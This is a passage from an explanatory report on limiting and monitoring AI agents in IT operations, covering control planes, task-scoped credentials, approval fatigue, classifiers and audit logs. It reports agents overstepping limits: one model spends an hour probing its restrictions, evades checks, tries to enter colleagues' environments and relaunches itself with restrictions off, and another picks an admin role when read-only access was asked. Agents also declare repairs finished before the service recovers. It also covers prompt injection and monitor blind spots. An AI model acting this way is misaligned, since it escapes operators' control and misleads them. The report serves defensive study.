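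Limits also have to be enforced somewhere the agent can't change them. Engineers at Microsoft first kept the harness, the tools, the credentials and the code the model wrote on one machine, then moved enforcement out of the agent's reach. Silverlock recommends enforcing limits in both the harness and the network, so that an agent that gets past one still faces the other. OpenAI's model spent an hour looking for a way around its restrictions, so a company should assume an agent will find any gap.

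### Identity, permissions and credentials

At AWS, according to the Financial Times, an AI tool had the same permissions as the engineer using it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues forbid this at Google because one badly worded prompt could then bring down systems that serve the whole world. Each agent gets its own identity, so Google's systems can block it from actions reserved for people and trace each change to the agent that made it. But an agent with its own identity can still do the same damage if an administrator gives its account a role as broad as the one in the Cost Explorer incident.

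The remedy for excessive permissions is least privilege, which means giving each person or program only the access its job requires. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) shows how far ordinary practice can be from this. If a user connects an agent to GitHub, where companies store code, using one of GitHub's older, broad access tokens, the agent gets about 40 tools that work on every repository the user can reach, and 16 of them can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the agent needs only two read-only tools.

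Limiting an agent's authority involves more than choosing its tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes limits on which tools an agent sees, when it may call them, what it may pass to them, how much data they return, and what it may hand to a sub-agent. An agent with permission to restart "a service" can restart the payments system, so its permission should name the services it covers. Even then, least privilege can't prevent the agent from restarting a permitted service at the wrong time.

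It is also hard to know in advance what access an agent will need. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that the developer of an ordinary program can list the files it uses, but a general-purpose agent may do something different each time, for a user who may know nothing about security. For example, an agent that has been summarising GitHub issues may next have to repair the code.

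One way to limit an agent's authority is to issue credentials for a single task. In Silverlock's design, a company approves a template for each type of task, and a broker issues a credential when the task begins. The credential might let one agent read three named tables for ten minutes. It expires by the time the task ends, and the system denies anything the template doesn't list. The harness holds the key needed to use the credential, and the model never has access to it, so a leaked credential is useless by itself. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) likewise recommends tying permissions to the current task instead of to an agent's lasting identity.

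A credential limited to one task prevents an agent from using access left over from earlier work, but it doesn't prevent harm within the task. It also stops the agent from doing some useful work. An agent at OpenAI repaired a data export overnight using access it already had. If its credential had covered only the original export, the repair might have had to wait until someone woke up.

*Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) measured this trade-off using 600 office tasks at an invented company. It weighted 15 permissions by how dangerous they were, then calculated how much of the weighted total each method withheld compared with giving every agent every permission. Limits based on the employee's department withheld 27.9 per cent. Adding a small model that read each task and predicted which permissions it needed raised this to 84.4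 per cent.

But the small model also withheld a necessary permission in 21 of the 100 test tasks, more than twice the 10 per cent Noyan had set in advance as the most a company could accept. The 84.4 per cent figure counts those mistakes as exposure removed. An attacker who can influence the task description may also be able to trick the model into granting too much. Noyan worked alone with synthetic data, so a real company's figures could be quite different, but his results suggest that a fully automatic version isn't ready.

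### Checks on each change

A dry run shows what a command would do without running it. Google requires every system that agents use to support dry runs, so that the agent, the safety software and human reviewers can see an action's effects beforehand. This can catch a command that affects far more than its author intended. If Kiro did delete a live environment, a dry run could have listed the live servers in it, although someone would still have had to read the list and object. A dry run can also become outdated if the system changes before the real run, and it can't show whether the action will fix the problem.

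Rate limits cap how many actions an agent can take in a given period. They stop an agent from repeating a mistake across thousands of machines before anyone notices. The automated process that wiped Google's Bigtable cluster might have erased only a few machines if it had been forced to pause after each one. However, rate limits don't protect against a single very large action, such as a command that may be able to delete a whole environment.

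A circuit breaker stops an agent automatically when something measurable goes wrong, such as a run of failed commands or a sudden jump in its use of computing power. Google uses circuit breakers to end runaway loops and requires that people be able to interrupt any agent action. A breaker trips only after some harm has begun, and only if the harm affects what it measures, so it wouldn't stop an agent that posted wrong advice on a forum while its measurements stayed normal.

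In a staged rollout, a company applies a change to a small share of its machines or users, watches the results, and then extends it. A fault that appears quickly affects few people, but slow or rare faults can still get through. Anthropic's image-processing code had run for weeks before requests with exactly 22 images exposed a bug. Staging also takes time, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect the usual waiting periods to become a bottleneck as AI increases the number of changes. They want automated checks to set the pace of each rollout.

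Requiring a second party's approval, as Amazon now does for access to production, can prevent one person or agent from carrying out a bad plan alone. But the second party may approve without looking closely. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa cite a figure from Anthropic that users of its coding agent approved 93 per cent of permission requests. Many of those requests were probably harmless, so the figure doesn't prove carelessness, but someone who approves nearly every request could easily miss a bad one.

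The second party can also be another agent. Google requires the agent that writes code to be strictly separate from the agent that tests or reviews it, so that they don't share a mistaken idea of what the code should do. Separation may help less if both agents run on the same model, because they could still have the same blind spots.

### How Google combines them

Google assesses the risk of every action an agent proposes against current conditions, so a request allowed at four in the morning may be refused at noon. The assessment considers whether a new version is being released, whether other incidents are open, the time of day, and how much of the service's error budget is left. An error budget is the amount of failure a service can have in a period before it misses its reliability target.

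Google also expands an agent's authority gradually, under a policy it calls progressive authorisation. An agent that makes changes starts at L2. It moves up only for specific, well-defined situations, and only after it has sustained a statistically significant success rate on incidents that experts have checked.

Actus, the control plane that checks and carries out AI Operator's changes, enforces both policies. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, it handles a request in three phases.

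1. **Planning.** Actus gives the agent a list of available tools, filtered to suit the situation, such as diverting traffic or adding capacity. The agent submits a request, and Actus fills in the missing details and turns it into an exact plan.
2. **Checking.** Actus performs a dry run, confirms that the action relates to an open incident, and looks for other actions under way that might conflict with it. If an agent asks to act alone but the risk is high or the system is behaving strangely, Actus lowers the request from L3 to L2 and asks an engineer to approve it.
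3. **Following up.** Actus keeps checking the infrastructure to find out whether the action worked. Engineers also have a "Red Button" that can pause every agent action in progress, block new ones, or remove L3 permission from all agents at once.

Actus verifies spare capacity and applies global rate limits whether the request comes from an agent or a person. This is a strength of the design, because a tired engineer can overload a service as easily as an agent can. It also lets Google replace the model behind AI Operator without changing the rules that constrain it. Papapanagiotou and colleagues go further and say that no underlying tool should be able to take down production by itself, whoever uses it.

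Malesevic and Heiser add that a separate AI system labels past incidents by type of risk, and agents can consult those labels before choosing a remedy.

InfoQ describes a gateway that uses the same arrangement as Google. The gateway treats agents as untrusted requesters and checks each request before it reaches any infrastructure.

Actus can check whether an action is safe more easily than whether it is correct. If Claude misread a lost cache again and asked a system like Actus for more servers, the request could pass every check because adding servers rarely breaks anything. The check for an open incident also has little value if an agent can open an incident itself, and Google doesn't say whether its agents can.

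Google also does not explain how Actus calculates its risk score, or publish how many requests it refuses or how many of those refusals are mistaken. The account comes from the people who built the system, and no outsider appears to have tested it. A central control plane is also a single point of failure. Silverlock argues that such a system must refuse all requests when it breaks, which is safest for the infrastructure but could leave agents unable to help during a large outage.

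### A capacity check with numbers

Suppose a service runs on five equal groups of servers, and an agent is about to take one group offline because of a suspected fault. The other four must take on its work, so their load rises by a quarter.

Each of the five groups can do at most 100 units of work. At 60 per cent load, they are doing 5 × 60 = 300 units in total. Four groups could handle that at 300 ÷ 4 = 75 units each, so the control plane allows the request. At 85 per cent load, the total is 425 units and four groups would each need to do about 106, which exceeds their capacity, so the control plane refuses. If it allowed the request and one of the four overloaded groups then failed, the other three would each face about 142 units and would probably fail too.

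The limit is 80 per cent load, at which the other four groups would be full. A careful company would leave room for surges. It might let the agent act alone if the remaining groups would stay below 90 per cent, require approval between 90 and 100, and refuse anything higher. At 76 per cent load, the four groups would rise to 95 per cent, so an engineer would have to approve the request. These thresholds are illustrative, since Google doesn't publish its own.

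Requests need to be assessed together as well as individually. Suppose five groups are each at 60 per cent load, and two agents each ask to remove a different one. Either request alone would leave four groups at 75 per cent, but together they would leave three at 100 per cent. This is why Actus checks for other actions in progress. The control plane should also check the load expected in an hour, because a group removed during a quiet spell may still be out of service when traffic peaks.

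Refusing the removal at 85 per cent isn't obviously right if the suspect group is failing every request it receives. Leaving the group in place means a fifth of all requests fail. Removing it leaves the other groups short by 25 units out of 425, or about 6 per cent of the work. Removal looks better on these figures, but overloaded servers tend to slow down for everybody, and users who retry add more load.

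Moving only part of the traffic may be better. If the company lets the four healthy groups run at up to 95 per cent, they can take 40 of the failing group's 85 units, which would save nearly half of the affected requests. The agent could then ask for more capacity and move the rest. A control plane that only approves or rejects requests would not reveal this option, so it should also return the amount it would allow.

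### Which actions to allow

The table applies these ideas to six common actions. It is a reasonable starting point for a company with little evidence about its own agent, and the company could relax some rules as it collects more.

| Action | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Read logs | Automatic | Reading rarely changes anything. The company should exclude logs that contain customers' private data and limit detailed logging, which can slow a service. |
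| Draft a change | Automatic | A draft has no effect until somebody reviews and merges it. |
| Restart a service | Automatic, within limits | The effect is usually brief and familiar. The agent should restart one group at a time, only if the others have room, and call a person if the restart fails. |
| Roll back a release | Approved by a person | A rollback is usually safe, but it can remove other changes that the service needs. |
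| Delete data | Forbidden | Nobody can reverse it without a good backup, and it is almost never urgent. |
| Message all staff | Approved by a person | Nobody can make colleagues unread a message, and many may act on a mistake at once. |

Some suppliers would give agents more authority. In TechTarget's *AI agents' role in IT infrastructure is expanding*, Itiel Shwartz of Komodor, which sells an operations agent, says the agent resolves about 30 per cent of cases alone and just notifies a person. The article lists rollbacks, restarts and scaling as routine work that agents can take over.

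Rollbacks deserve more caution because returning to the last working version may also remove a security fix added since. This can happen when developers merge dozens of changes in quick succession, and Papapanagiotou and colleagues expect AI to make the problem worse. Google would prefer to switch off only the faulty feature or write a small repair. A company that releases once a week faces less of this risk and could reasonably let its agent roll back without asking.

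A company should enforce the ban on deletion through the agent's credentials as well as its instructions. If a task requires deletion, the agent can draft the command and a person can run it. The company should also check whether other permitted actions, such as rebuilding an environment, can delete data as a side effect.

### What tight limits cost

Approval takes time, especially at night. Fu and colleagues' agents typically needed 3.3 minutes to make their first correct change. If an engineer took the five minutes that Google allows for acknowledging a page, the total time would more than double. That delay may be acceptable for a slow internal report but costly when customers can't pay.

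Limits that block legitimate work also tempt people to remove them. Silverlock notes that the staff who set permissions may grant too much to avoid support requests. He suggests reviewing the records for each type of task, then proposing to remove permissions that agents never use or add ones they repeatedly fail without. A person should approve each change, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine, and an unused permission may exist for a rare emergency. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends judging a system by its wrongful refusals, delays and burden on users as well as by the attacks it stops.

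A broad task can also require permissions that are harmless separately but dangerous together. Security researchers worry most about an agent that can read private data, read text from outsiders, and send information out. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a reported case in which an attacker placed an instruction in a public GitHub repository. An agent that read the instruction could be steered into copying its user's private code and publishing it, using only access it legitimately had.

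An agent that triages incidents can easily end up with all three abilities. It reads internal logs, may read customers' complaints, and posts its findings, sometimes where customers can see them. A company could forbid the combination, but it might then lose much of the agent's value. Noyan tested bans on combinations with and without his task-reading model. Without the model, the bans removed 11.5 to 13.6 per cent of the weighted permissions in three departments and blocked 6 to 31 per cent of those departments' legitimate tasks. When the model was working, the bans added no measurable benefit.

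A less drastic approach is to narrow the agent's permissions as the task proceeds. Under Silverlock's proposal, an agent loses access to certain outside destinations before it receives protected data, and doesn't get that access back during the task. The triage agent could still post to an approved internal channel. Work that needs the lost access has to start as a new, isolated task, and protected data can enter that task only with restrictions at least as strict. This would have stopped the theft of private code if the policy had covered the repositories holding the code and the public site. A policy with broad categories would also block harmless messages.

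Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose charging the agent for extra authority from a limited budget. Permissions expire automatically, and more powerful ones cost more. The price also rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination of abilities. It is multiplied by 1 ÷ (1 − φ), where φ is the fraction of the combination that the agent has already held during the session. For a combination of three abilities, the multiplier is 1.5 after the agent has held one and 3 after it has held two, and the system refuses the third at any price. Giving up a permission doesn't lower φ, because the agent may still remember what it read.

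The agent can see these prices and choose a lower-priced way to do the task. But a model has no inherent reason to save its budget, so separate software must enforce the limits even if the agent ignores the prices. The scheme also relies on correct labels. If somebody labels a tool as unable to send data outside when it can, the agent could acquire the whole forbidden combination without being charged for it. Nobody has yet tested the full scheme on a working system.

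## Can people and monitoring systems keep watch?

Limits on an agent's authority stop only the actions that somebody thought to forbid. Bad advice, a wrong diagnosis or a badly timed restart can still get through, so someone has to watch the work. This was easier when people both wrote and reviewed the changes, because both jobs went at a human pace.

### The volume of changes

Emma Tang's data platform team at OpenAI handles five to ten times as many pull requests as it did a year ago, according to the publication Every. Much of the code comes from colleagues outside engineering. Some of them don't know Flink, a system that analyses continuous streams of data, but have Codex write programs for it. When one of these programs breaks, its author often doesn't understand it well enough to help, so Tang's engineers have to deal with it. Internal reliability problems, such as late data and dashboards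 that won't load, have also increased. With ten times as many changes, each one has to be a tenth as likely to cause an incident for the number of incidents to stay the same.

The separate team that runs OpenAI's data analytics agent tries to filter changes before its automated and human reviewers see them. Shared Codex skills help authors test, document and refine a change before they submit it, which removes many of the unworkable ones. If a change is risky, the team also asks extra agents specific questions, such as whether a rewrite could disrupt another system. This lets people focus on the changes that could do the most damage, but somebody still has to look at all of them.

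*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) measured how review changed at a mid-sized software company where output grew this way. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer within a year, and the company reached it in the tenth month. The company gave the researchers records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, and took no part in the analysis.

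| Measure | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share that another person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a reviewer wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | About 19% | About 84% |

The total number of pull requests grew 3.1 times because the company also had more active developers. The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that no second person reviewed rose from roughly 11% to about 32%, so there were about nine times as many of them.

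Reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, about 65 of the 310 compared with 39 of the 100, but most of the extra human review consisted of approvals without a comment. The median reviewer gave twice as many of these approvals a month as before and commented no more often, though some of the approvals may have followed a careful reading.

The code didn't obviously get worse. The share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. In the two weeks after merging AI-written code, developers were no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature. He and colleagues treat this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that their measures miss incidents, hidden defects and code that becomes harder to maintain. A team also has to notice a fault before it can reverse the change, and fewer people were looking for faults. The company was unusually keen on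 AI and didn't limit spending on it, so most other companies should expect smaller effects.

Public code shows a milder version of the same trend. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined open-source projects at 224 organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80 per cent of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate was typically about 8 percentage points lower for those with signs of AI use. That gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may account for it. Among contributors the paper calls "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the review rate fell from about 50 per cent in early 2024, before these tools were in use, to below 30 per cent. Agents therefore seem to have widened an existing gap between this group and other contributors.

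Reviewers increasingly use AI themselves. In a survey of developers, *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026) found that 79 per cent used it to understand pull requests or guide their review, 25 per cent to decide which changes deserved attention, and 14 per cent to direct other review agents. Interviews suggested that growing review volume had pushed some developers towards AI. Most said they check whether an AI reviewer's comments are valid, but it is harder to check for something the AI never mentioned, so a reviewer who starts from its summary may overlook the same things.

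### Approving without looking

Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated system's output without checking it enough. Approval fatigue is a related problem in which people who get many requests, nearly all harmless, stop reading them properly.

Anthropic has published unusually detailed figures on how well both people and monitoring systems keep watch. Its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of Claude Code's requests to run a command or change a file, up from 93 per cent earlier. The company ran an experiment to find out how people respond to requests that they shouldn't approve.

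A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and gave them coding work in a purpose-built environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command that would never run. The testers rejected 13.6 per cent of these commands. They rejected about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests. A classifier, a separate model that checks each action before it runs, blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

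Anthropic published these results to explain why Claude Code would stop asking most users for permission by default, so it had an interest in people doing badly. The testers were also working on code they didn't own, where a mistake would have no consequences for them. But they knew that someone was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The decline over longer sessions is consistent with approval fatigue.

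An on-call engineer who gets two approval requests a night about a familiar service may judge them much better than someone who gets fifty in an afternoon. People also seem to pay more attention to bigger decisions. When Claude presents whole plans for approval, users reject 39 per cent of them. Users may often reject a plan because they prefer a different approach, so this figure doesn't measure how well they spot danger, but it does suggest that they read the plans. A company that wants meaningful approval should therefore ask for it rarely, and show the engineer the whole repair instead of each command.

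People also turn the checks off when they get too many requests. By June 2026, 62 per cent of Claude Code users had at some point bypassed permissions or chosen not to be asked again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks off.

In practice, then, the alternative to an automated check is often no check. Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3 per cent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 per cent of those with the classifier. This is weaker evidence than the experiment because users chose their own mode and a model graded the harm. Even so, the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves.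 That is good advice, provided reviewers have enough time and few enough requests to do it properly.

### Whether engineers should keep their old skills

A reviewer can recognise a bad repair only if they know what a good one looks like. In "Ironies of Automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automation tends to undermine this knowledge. Designers automate the parts of a job that they understand well and leave people to watch the machine and take over when it fails. Operators who rarely take over lose their skills, yet they have to step in when something unusual is happening. Bainbridge added that even motivated people can't keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where little happens. She concluded that operators of the most reliable automatic systems may need the most training, because they get the least practice.

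Palcuie has the same worry about incident response at Anthropic. He attributes senior engineers' skill to having been through many outages and watched other people debug them, rather than to being smarter than everyone else. If Claude finds the fault and suggests a rollback, the engineer who approves it may learn very little. Junior engineers may never get the easier incidents they would have trained on, and could misjudge their response to a big one that the model can't fix. He also points out that engineers who get woken by a recurring fault have a strong reason to fix its cause, and that this reason weakens if an agent deals with the fault every night.

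In Google's white paper, by contrast, Papapanagiotou and colleagues call it "counterproductive" to preserve manual skills that can't keep up with the scale of the work. They want engineers to work on AI safety instead, by designing guardrails, preparing the data for testing agents and governing what the agents may do. They argue that human review can't grow as fast as machine-written code, and Google expects the same of human responses to outages.

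They have a point about routine work. Few companies would suffer if their engineers forgot the exact syntax of a restart command. Palcuie also describes a colleague, two or three months into the job and not yet trained for on-call work, who pointed Claude Code at some logs and found the cause of a crash before Palcuie had read two pages of them. He thinks it helped that the newcomer didn't share his habit of reading logs by hand.

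However, Google's plan depends on the judgement people acquire by handling incidents, because people still deal with novel failures at L3. Suppose an engineer used to handle 40 incidents a year and an agent now resolves 36 of them. The remaining four are probably the hardest, and the engineer now gets only a tenth as much practice.

Google also relies on human judgement for its gold data, the expert-checked examples it uses to test agents. When an engineer declares an incident mitigated, software suggests a description of the exact remedy, and the engineer accepts, changes or rejects it. This saves a lot of labelling work. But if busy engineers accept these suggestions as readily as Claude Code users accept permission requests, wrong labels will get into the gold data, which Google uses to decide whether to give an agent more authority.

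There is little direct evidence on skill loss. Work cited by He and colleagues suggests that long reliance on AI can erode the skills needed to evaluate and debug its output, but it is a conceptual framework and doesn't measure engineers' skills before and after they rely on AI. The Flink programmers at OpenAI illustrate a different problem, since they never had the skill.

Bainbridge's argument seems strong enough to act on without waiting for better data. A company can let command-line habits fade but should keep engineers practising diagnosis, for example by giving them some incidents to investigate before they see the agent's answer. This would also show how often the engineer and the agent disagree. It would slow the response to those incidents, so the company should choose minor ones.

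### Watching whole trajectories

If people can't watch everything, software has to monitor some of it. The simplest monitors check one action at a time. OpenAI relied heavily on such checks until its long-running model got around some of them. OpenAI then added a monitor that follows the model's whole trajectory.

The difference between checking a single action and checking the task's history matters most in long tasks. Suppose an engineer tells an agent to leave the billing database alone, and three hours later the agent edits a shared configuration file that the database uses. A check on that edit alone would show an ordinary change to a file the agent is allowed to modify. A monitor with access to the original instruction and the steps since then might detect the conflict.

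OpenAI's monitor checks the session as it runs for signs that the model is bypassing a user's instruction or a safety boundary. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who can inspect what the model has done and let the session continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious and has since tried to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This gives the user one decision about a whole session, which should cause less fatigue than dozens of requests about single commands. But it relies on a user being there, so if the monitor pauses an overnight repair while everyone is asleep, the work waits until morning. Waiting is reasonable when the alarm is real, but false alarms would cause annoying delays.

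OpenAI replayed some situations in which the model had misbehaved, and the new safeguards did better than the old ones. However, the company described the set of situations as small and didn't report what share of the misbehaviour the safeguards caught. The model also didn't always repeat its earlier behaviour, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct the situations perfectly. The replay is therefore a useful check on known failures, but it provides little evidence about how the monitor handles new ones.

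The safeguards missed the attempts to enter colleagues' computing environments and the command to stop every process. They also missed a case in which the model started a second Codex session with its usual restrictions off, although it could have done the job with them on. OpenAI rated this as low severity too, but it deserves attention because removing restrictions unnecessarily makes every later mistake more dangerous.

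Anthropic's classifier combines the two approaches. It approves or blocks individual actions, but bases each decision on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls so far. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that file reads and edits inside the project folder skip the classifier, which handles riskier actions such as shell commands. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and looks for a safer way to do the job. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness stops the agent and asks a person, or ends the session if no one is connected.

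Anthropic uses the classifier on its own staff's work and has described some of the actions the classifier stopped. In one long session, Claude tried to kill processes across about two thousand pods (small units in which programs run) and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs running on hundreds of processors, which would have been very expensive. In another, someone asked for read-only access to billing information and Claude picked a role with full administrative control. The Cost Explorer outage also involved an overly broad role, but in this case an agent was about to create the problem.

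The classifier's fast first stage flags anything suspicious, and its slower second stage reasons about whatever the first flagged. Anthropic tested both stages on 10,000 real tool calls by its staff and on 52 real cases in which an agent had tried to do more than it should.

| Version | Harmless actions blocked | Overreaching actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

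The second stage removes most of the false alarms but also clears some actions it should block. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. Because there were only 52 cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent. Anthropic acknowledges that the classifier is worse than careful human approval but better than no check.

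### OpenAI's alert procedure

Blocking an action works when a monitor can judge it quickly, but more ambiguous cases need an investigation. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company handles them. Small detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything worrying to increasingly powerful automated investigators, which examine the model's tool use, the reasoning available to them and the full sequence of events.

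OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of its monitoring system detecting something concerning. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. They then have another 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

This default is the best part of the procedure. Tired responders who can't decide what happened will often be tempted to let the work continue, but the rule makes uncertainty a reason to stop. OpenAI describes what it expects of teams without reporting what they have done, so it is less clear how often they follow the rule.

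The two limits together allow up to an hour between the first sign of trouble and the pause, but a destructive command may take only seconds. An alert like this suits behaviour that builds up slowly. For a command that could wipe a database, a company needs a check that acts before the command runs.

OpenAI estimates that monitoring uses roughly 20 per cent as much computing power as the work it monitors, although this varies a lot. A company with a similar system that spent $10,000 a month running its agents would spend about $2,000 more on monitoring them, before paying anyone to answer alerts. That seems cheap compared with a long outage, but the estimate comes mainly from training and evaluation, so monitoring other workloads could cost more or less.

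The procedure covers training runs and evaluations in which OpenAI's more capable models use tools. Since 7 August 2026, it has also covered every internal use of GPT-6 Astra with tools, which would include operations work. OpenAI later extended similar monitoring to outside customers' use of Astra. It also reported that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

### How many alerts are real

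Even a very accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if harmful sessions are rare. Suppose agents run 10,000 sessions, 10 of them harmful, and the monitor detects 95 per cent of harmful sessions and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. It would flag about 100 harmless sessions and 9 or 10 harmful ones.

- It catches 10 × 0.95 = 9.5 harmful sessions on average.
- It also flags 9,990 × 0.01 = 99.9 harmless ones.
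- Of the 109.4 alerts, 9.5 ÷ 109.4, or about 9 per cent, are real.

Responders would have to investigate 11 to 12 alerts for every harmful session they found. If each investigation took half an hour, the whole batch would take about 55 hours.

Catching more of the harmful sessions would barely raise the share of alerts that are real. A monitor that caught all 10 harmful sessions would still raise about 100 false alarms, so only about 9 per cent of its alerts would be real. Cutting the false positive rate from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent would help far more, leaving about 10 false alarms and making nearly half of the alerts real.

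A second check has a similar effect, which is why both OpenAI and Anthropic use staged checks. Suppose it dismisses 90 per cent of the false alarms and 10 per cent of the real ones. About 10 false alarms and 8.6 real ones remain, so 46 per cent of the alerts are real, but roughly one more harmful session goes unreported.

The share of real alerts also falls as agents improve. If only 1 session in 10,000 were harmful, the original monitor would still raise about 100 false alarms per 10,000 sessions, and less than 1 per cent of its alerts would be real. A team that had found nothing in a hundred alerts might well dismiss the next one too quickly.

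Published error rates don't all count the same thing. Anthropic's 0.4 per cent is per action, while the example's 1 per cent is per session. If a session involves 100 actions and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is 1 − 0.996^100, or about 33 per cent. In practice, errors probably cluster, and sessions vary in length. Gusto, a company that uses the classifier, sees at least one block in about 10 per cent of its sessions, counting any justified blocks as well as false ones.

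A false block barely disrupts Anthropic's users, because the agent usually tries something else. It is much more disruptive to page three teams at OpenAI over a false alarm. A company can therefore make automatic blocks fairly sensitive, but should be stricter about when to page people.

### When the monitor resembles the agent

In these calculations, the monitor's chance of missing a harmful session doesn't depend on what kind of mistake the agent made. That may overstate how well the monitor works when it and the agent are closely related models. Anthropic's classifier, for example, ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 when the company first described it, so one Claude model was judging the actions of another.

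Anthropic deals with part of the problem by withholding information from the classifier. The classifier doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the agent can't talk it into a bad decision. It doesn't receive the results of tool calls either, which protects it from hostile instructions in a web page or file. When Anthropic tried including both, the classifier did worse on its test of overreaching actions. But without them, the classifier sometimes can't determine where the agent got a detail, such as the name of a job it is trying to cancel.

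Hiding the agent's reasoning from the monitor keeps the agent from persuading it, but doesn't give the monitor different knowledge. Claude repeatedly misreads a lost cache as a rise in demand. A second Claude model looking at the same graph might well make the same mistake on its own and approve the request for more servers.

Shared errors can make a second check much weaker than it appears. Suppose an agent makes a serious mistake in 5 per cent of tasks and a monitor misses 10 per cent of mistakes in general. If their errors are unrelated, 0.5 per cent of tasks end with an undetected mistake. If the monitor misses half of the agent's mistakes because it would have made them too, 2.5 per cent do, which is five times as high.

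The same applies to long chains of checks. Venkat Venkataramani, who runs OpenAI's applied infrastructure engineering, told Every that the way to handle the large volume of AI-written code is to pass it through perhaps ten filters. Ten independent filters that each caught half of the faults would let through only about 1 in 1,000. But if every filter misses the same 1 in 20 faults because they look harmless, at least that share will get through, however many filters the company adds.

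Anthropic's experiment suggests that even people and models tend to miss the same dangerous commands. The classifier let through 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. If the testers' errors had been unrelated to the classifier's, the testers should have caught about 16 of those 116, but they caught 6. Some dangerous commands probably look harmless to both people and models. The numbers are small, and the experiment compared a model with people, so it doesn't measure how much the errors of two Claude models overlap, which could easily be more.

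Testing by outsiders can expose weaknesses that a company's own models and staff share. Apollo Research, a British AI safety organisation, spent two weeks attacking Anthropic's classifier with artificial examples. Anthropic then strengthened the classifier, and Apollo retested it on attacks that Anthropic had never had access to. Overall, the share of attacks it missed fell from 12 to 7 per cent. But these were deliberate attacks, and a test built from honest operational mistakes could produce quite different results.

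A company can also use a monitor from another supplier, as Somarouthu's team at Amazon does when it sends ambiguous evidence to models from three providers. This probably helps, but different suppliers' models may still share some misconceptions. The company also has to let a second supplier see its internal work.

Giving the monitor different information may help more. Tang wants each team to supply a review agent that applies the team's expertise to changes another agent writes for the team's system. At Anthropic, such an agent could use Palcuie's knowledge of what a lost cache looks like.

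Some checks don't need a model. For example, a program could flag a lost cache by comparing the number of requests arriving from outside with the amount of prefill work, regardless of what the agent and its monitor concluded from the graph.

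## What records make the work auditable?

Monitoring catches some mistakes as they happen, but others are found only days or weeks later. Investigators then depend on the records the company kept. The most important is the audit log, a protected record of who or what took each action, when, and with whose approval.

People leave patchy records of their work. According to Papapanagiotou and colleagues, evidence of what Google's engineers did during an incident is often spread across chat messages, notes and typed commands, so Google built software that pieces the sequence together. An agent should be easier to audit because its actions pass through a harness that can save each step, though the company has to decide beforehand what to keep.

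### What an investigator needs to reconstruct

The log should name whoever delegated the task. That is simple when an engineer typed a request, but Amazon's triage agent starts when an alarm fires. For an agent like that, the log should identify the alarm and the person who approved the rule that lets the alarm start the agent.

The investigator also needs the exact versions of the model, the harness and the instructions. Anthropic's data definitions can change several times a day, so an answer that looks wrong on Friday may have come from a model that correctly followed Monday's instructions.

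What the agent read can matter just as much, so the company should save a copy of it. An engineer at Amazon followed bad advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated wiki. If somebody had corrected the page before the investigation, a log containing only a link to it would have made the tool appear to have invented the advice.

For each change, the log should record the exact command, the systems it affected, who approved the change and when, and what the approver could see. Such an entry would show whether an engineer approved the disputed deletion at AWS. The log should also include refused requests, because an agent that tried a forbidden command five times before finding another route needs more attention than one that took the permitted route first.

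Finally, the investigator needs a record of the system's state before and after the change, to tell whether the agent caused a fault or the fault already existed. Monitoring software should record both states rather than the agent, because the agents that Fu and colleagues tested often declared a repair finished before the service had recovered.

The table shows an invented record for a rollback of an online shop's checkout service.

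| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Record | 4182, written on 5 October 2026 at 02:46:30 |
| Task | Incident 7731: find and stop the checkout errors |
| Delegated by | Alarm rule 88, approved by M. Okafor on 1 September |
| Agent | checkout-responder, version 2.8 |
| Model | Requested: example-large. Answered: example-large-2026-09-14 |
| Harness and instructions | Harness 6.1; instructions version 57, hash 9c1e… |
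| Read | Error logs from 02:20 to 02:38, release history and runbook 12; saved copies, hash 41d7… |
| Dry run | Shown at 02:40:31: 40 machines affected, no database changes |
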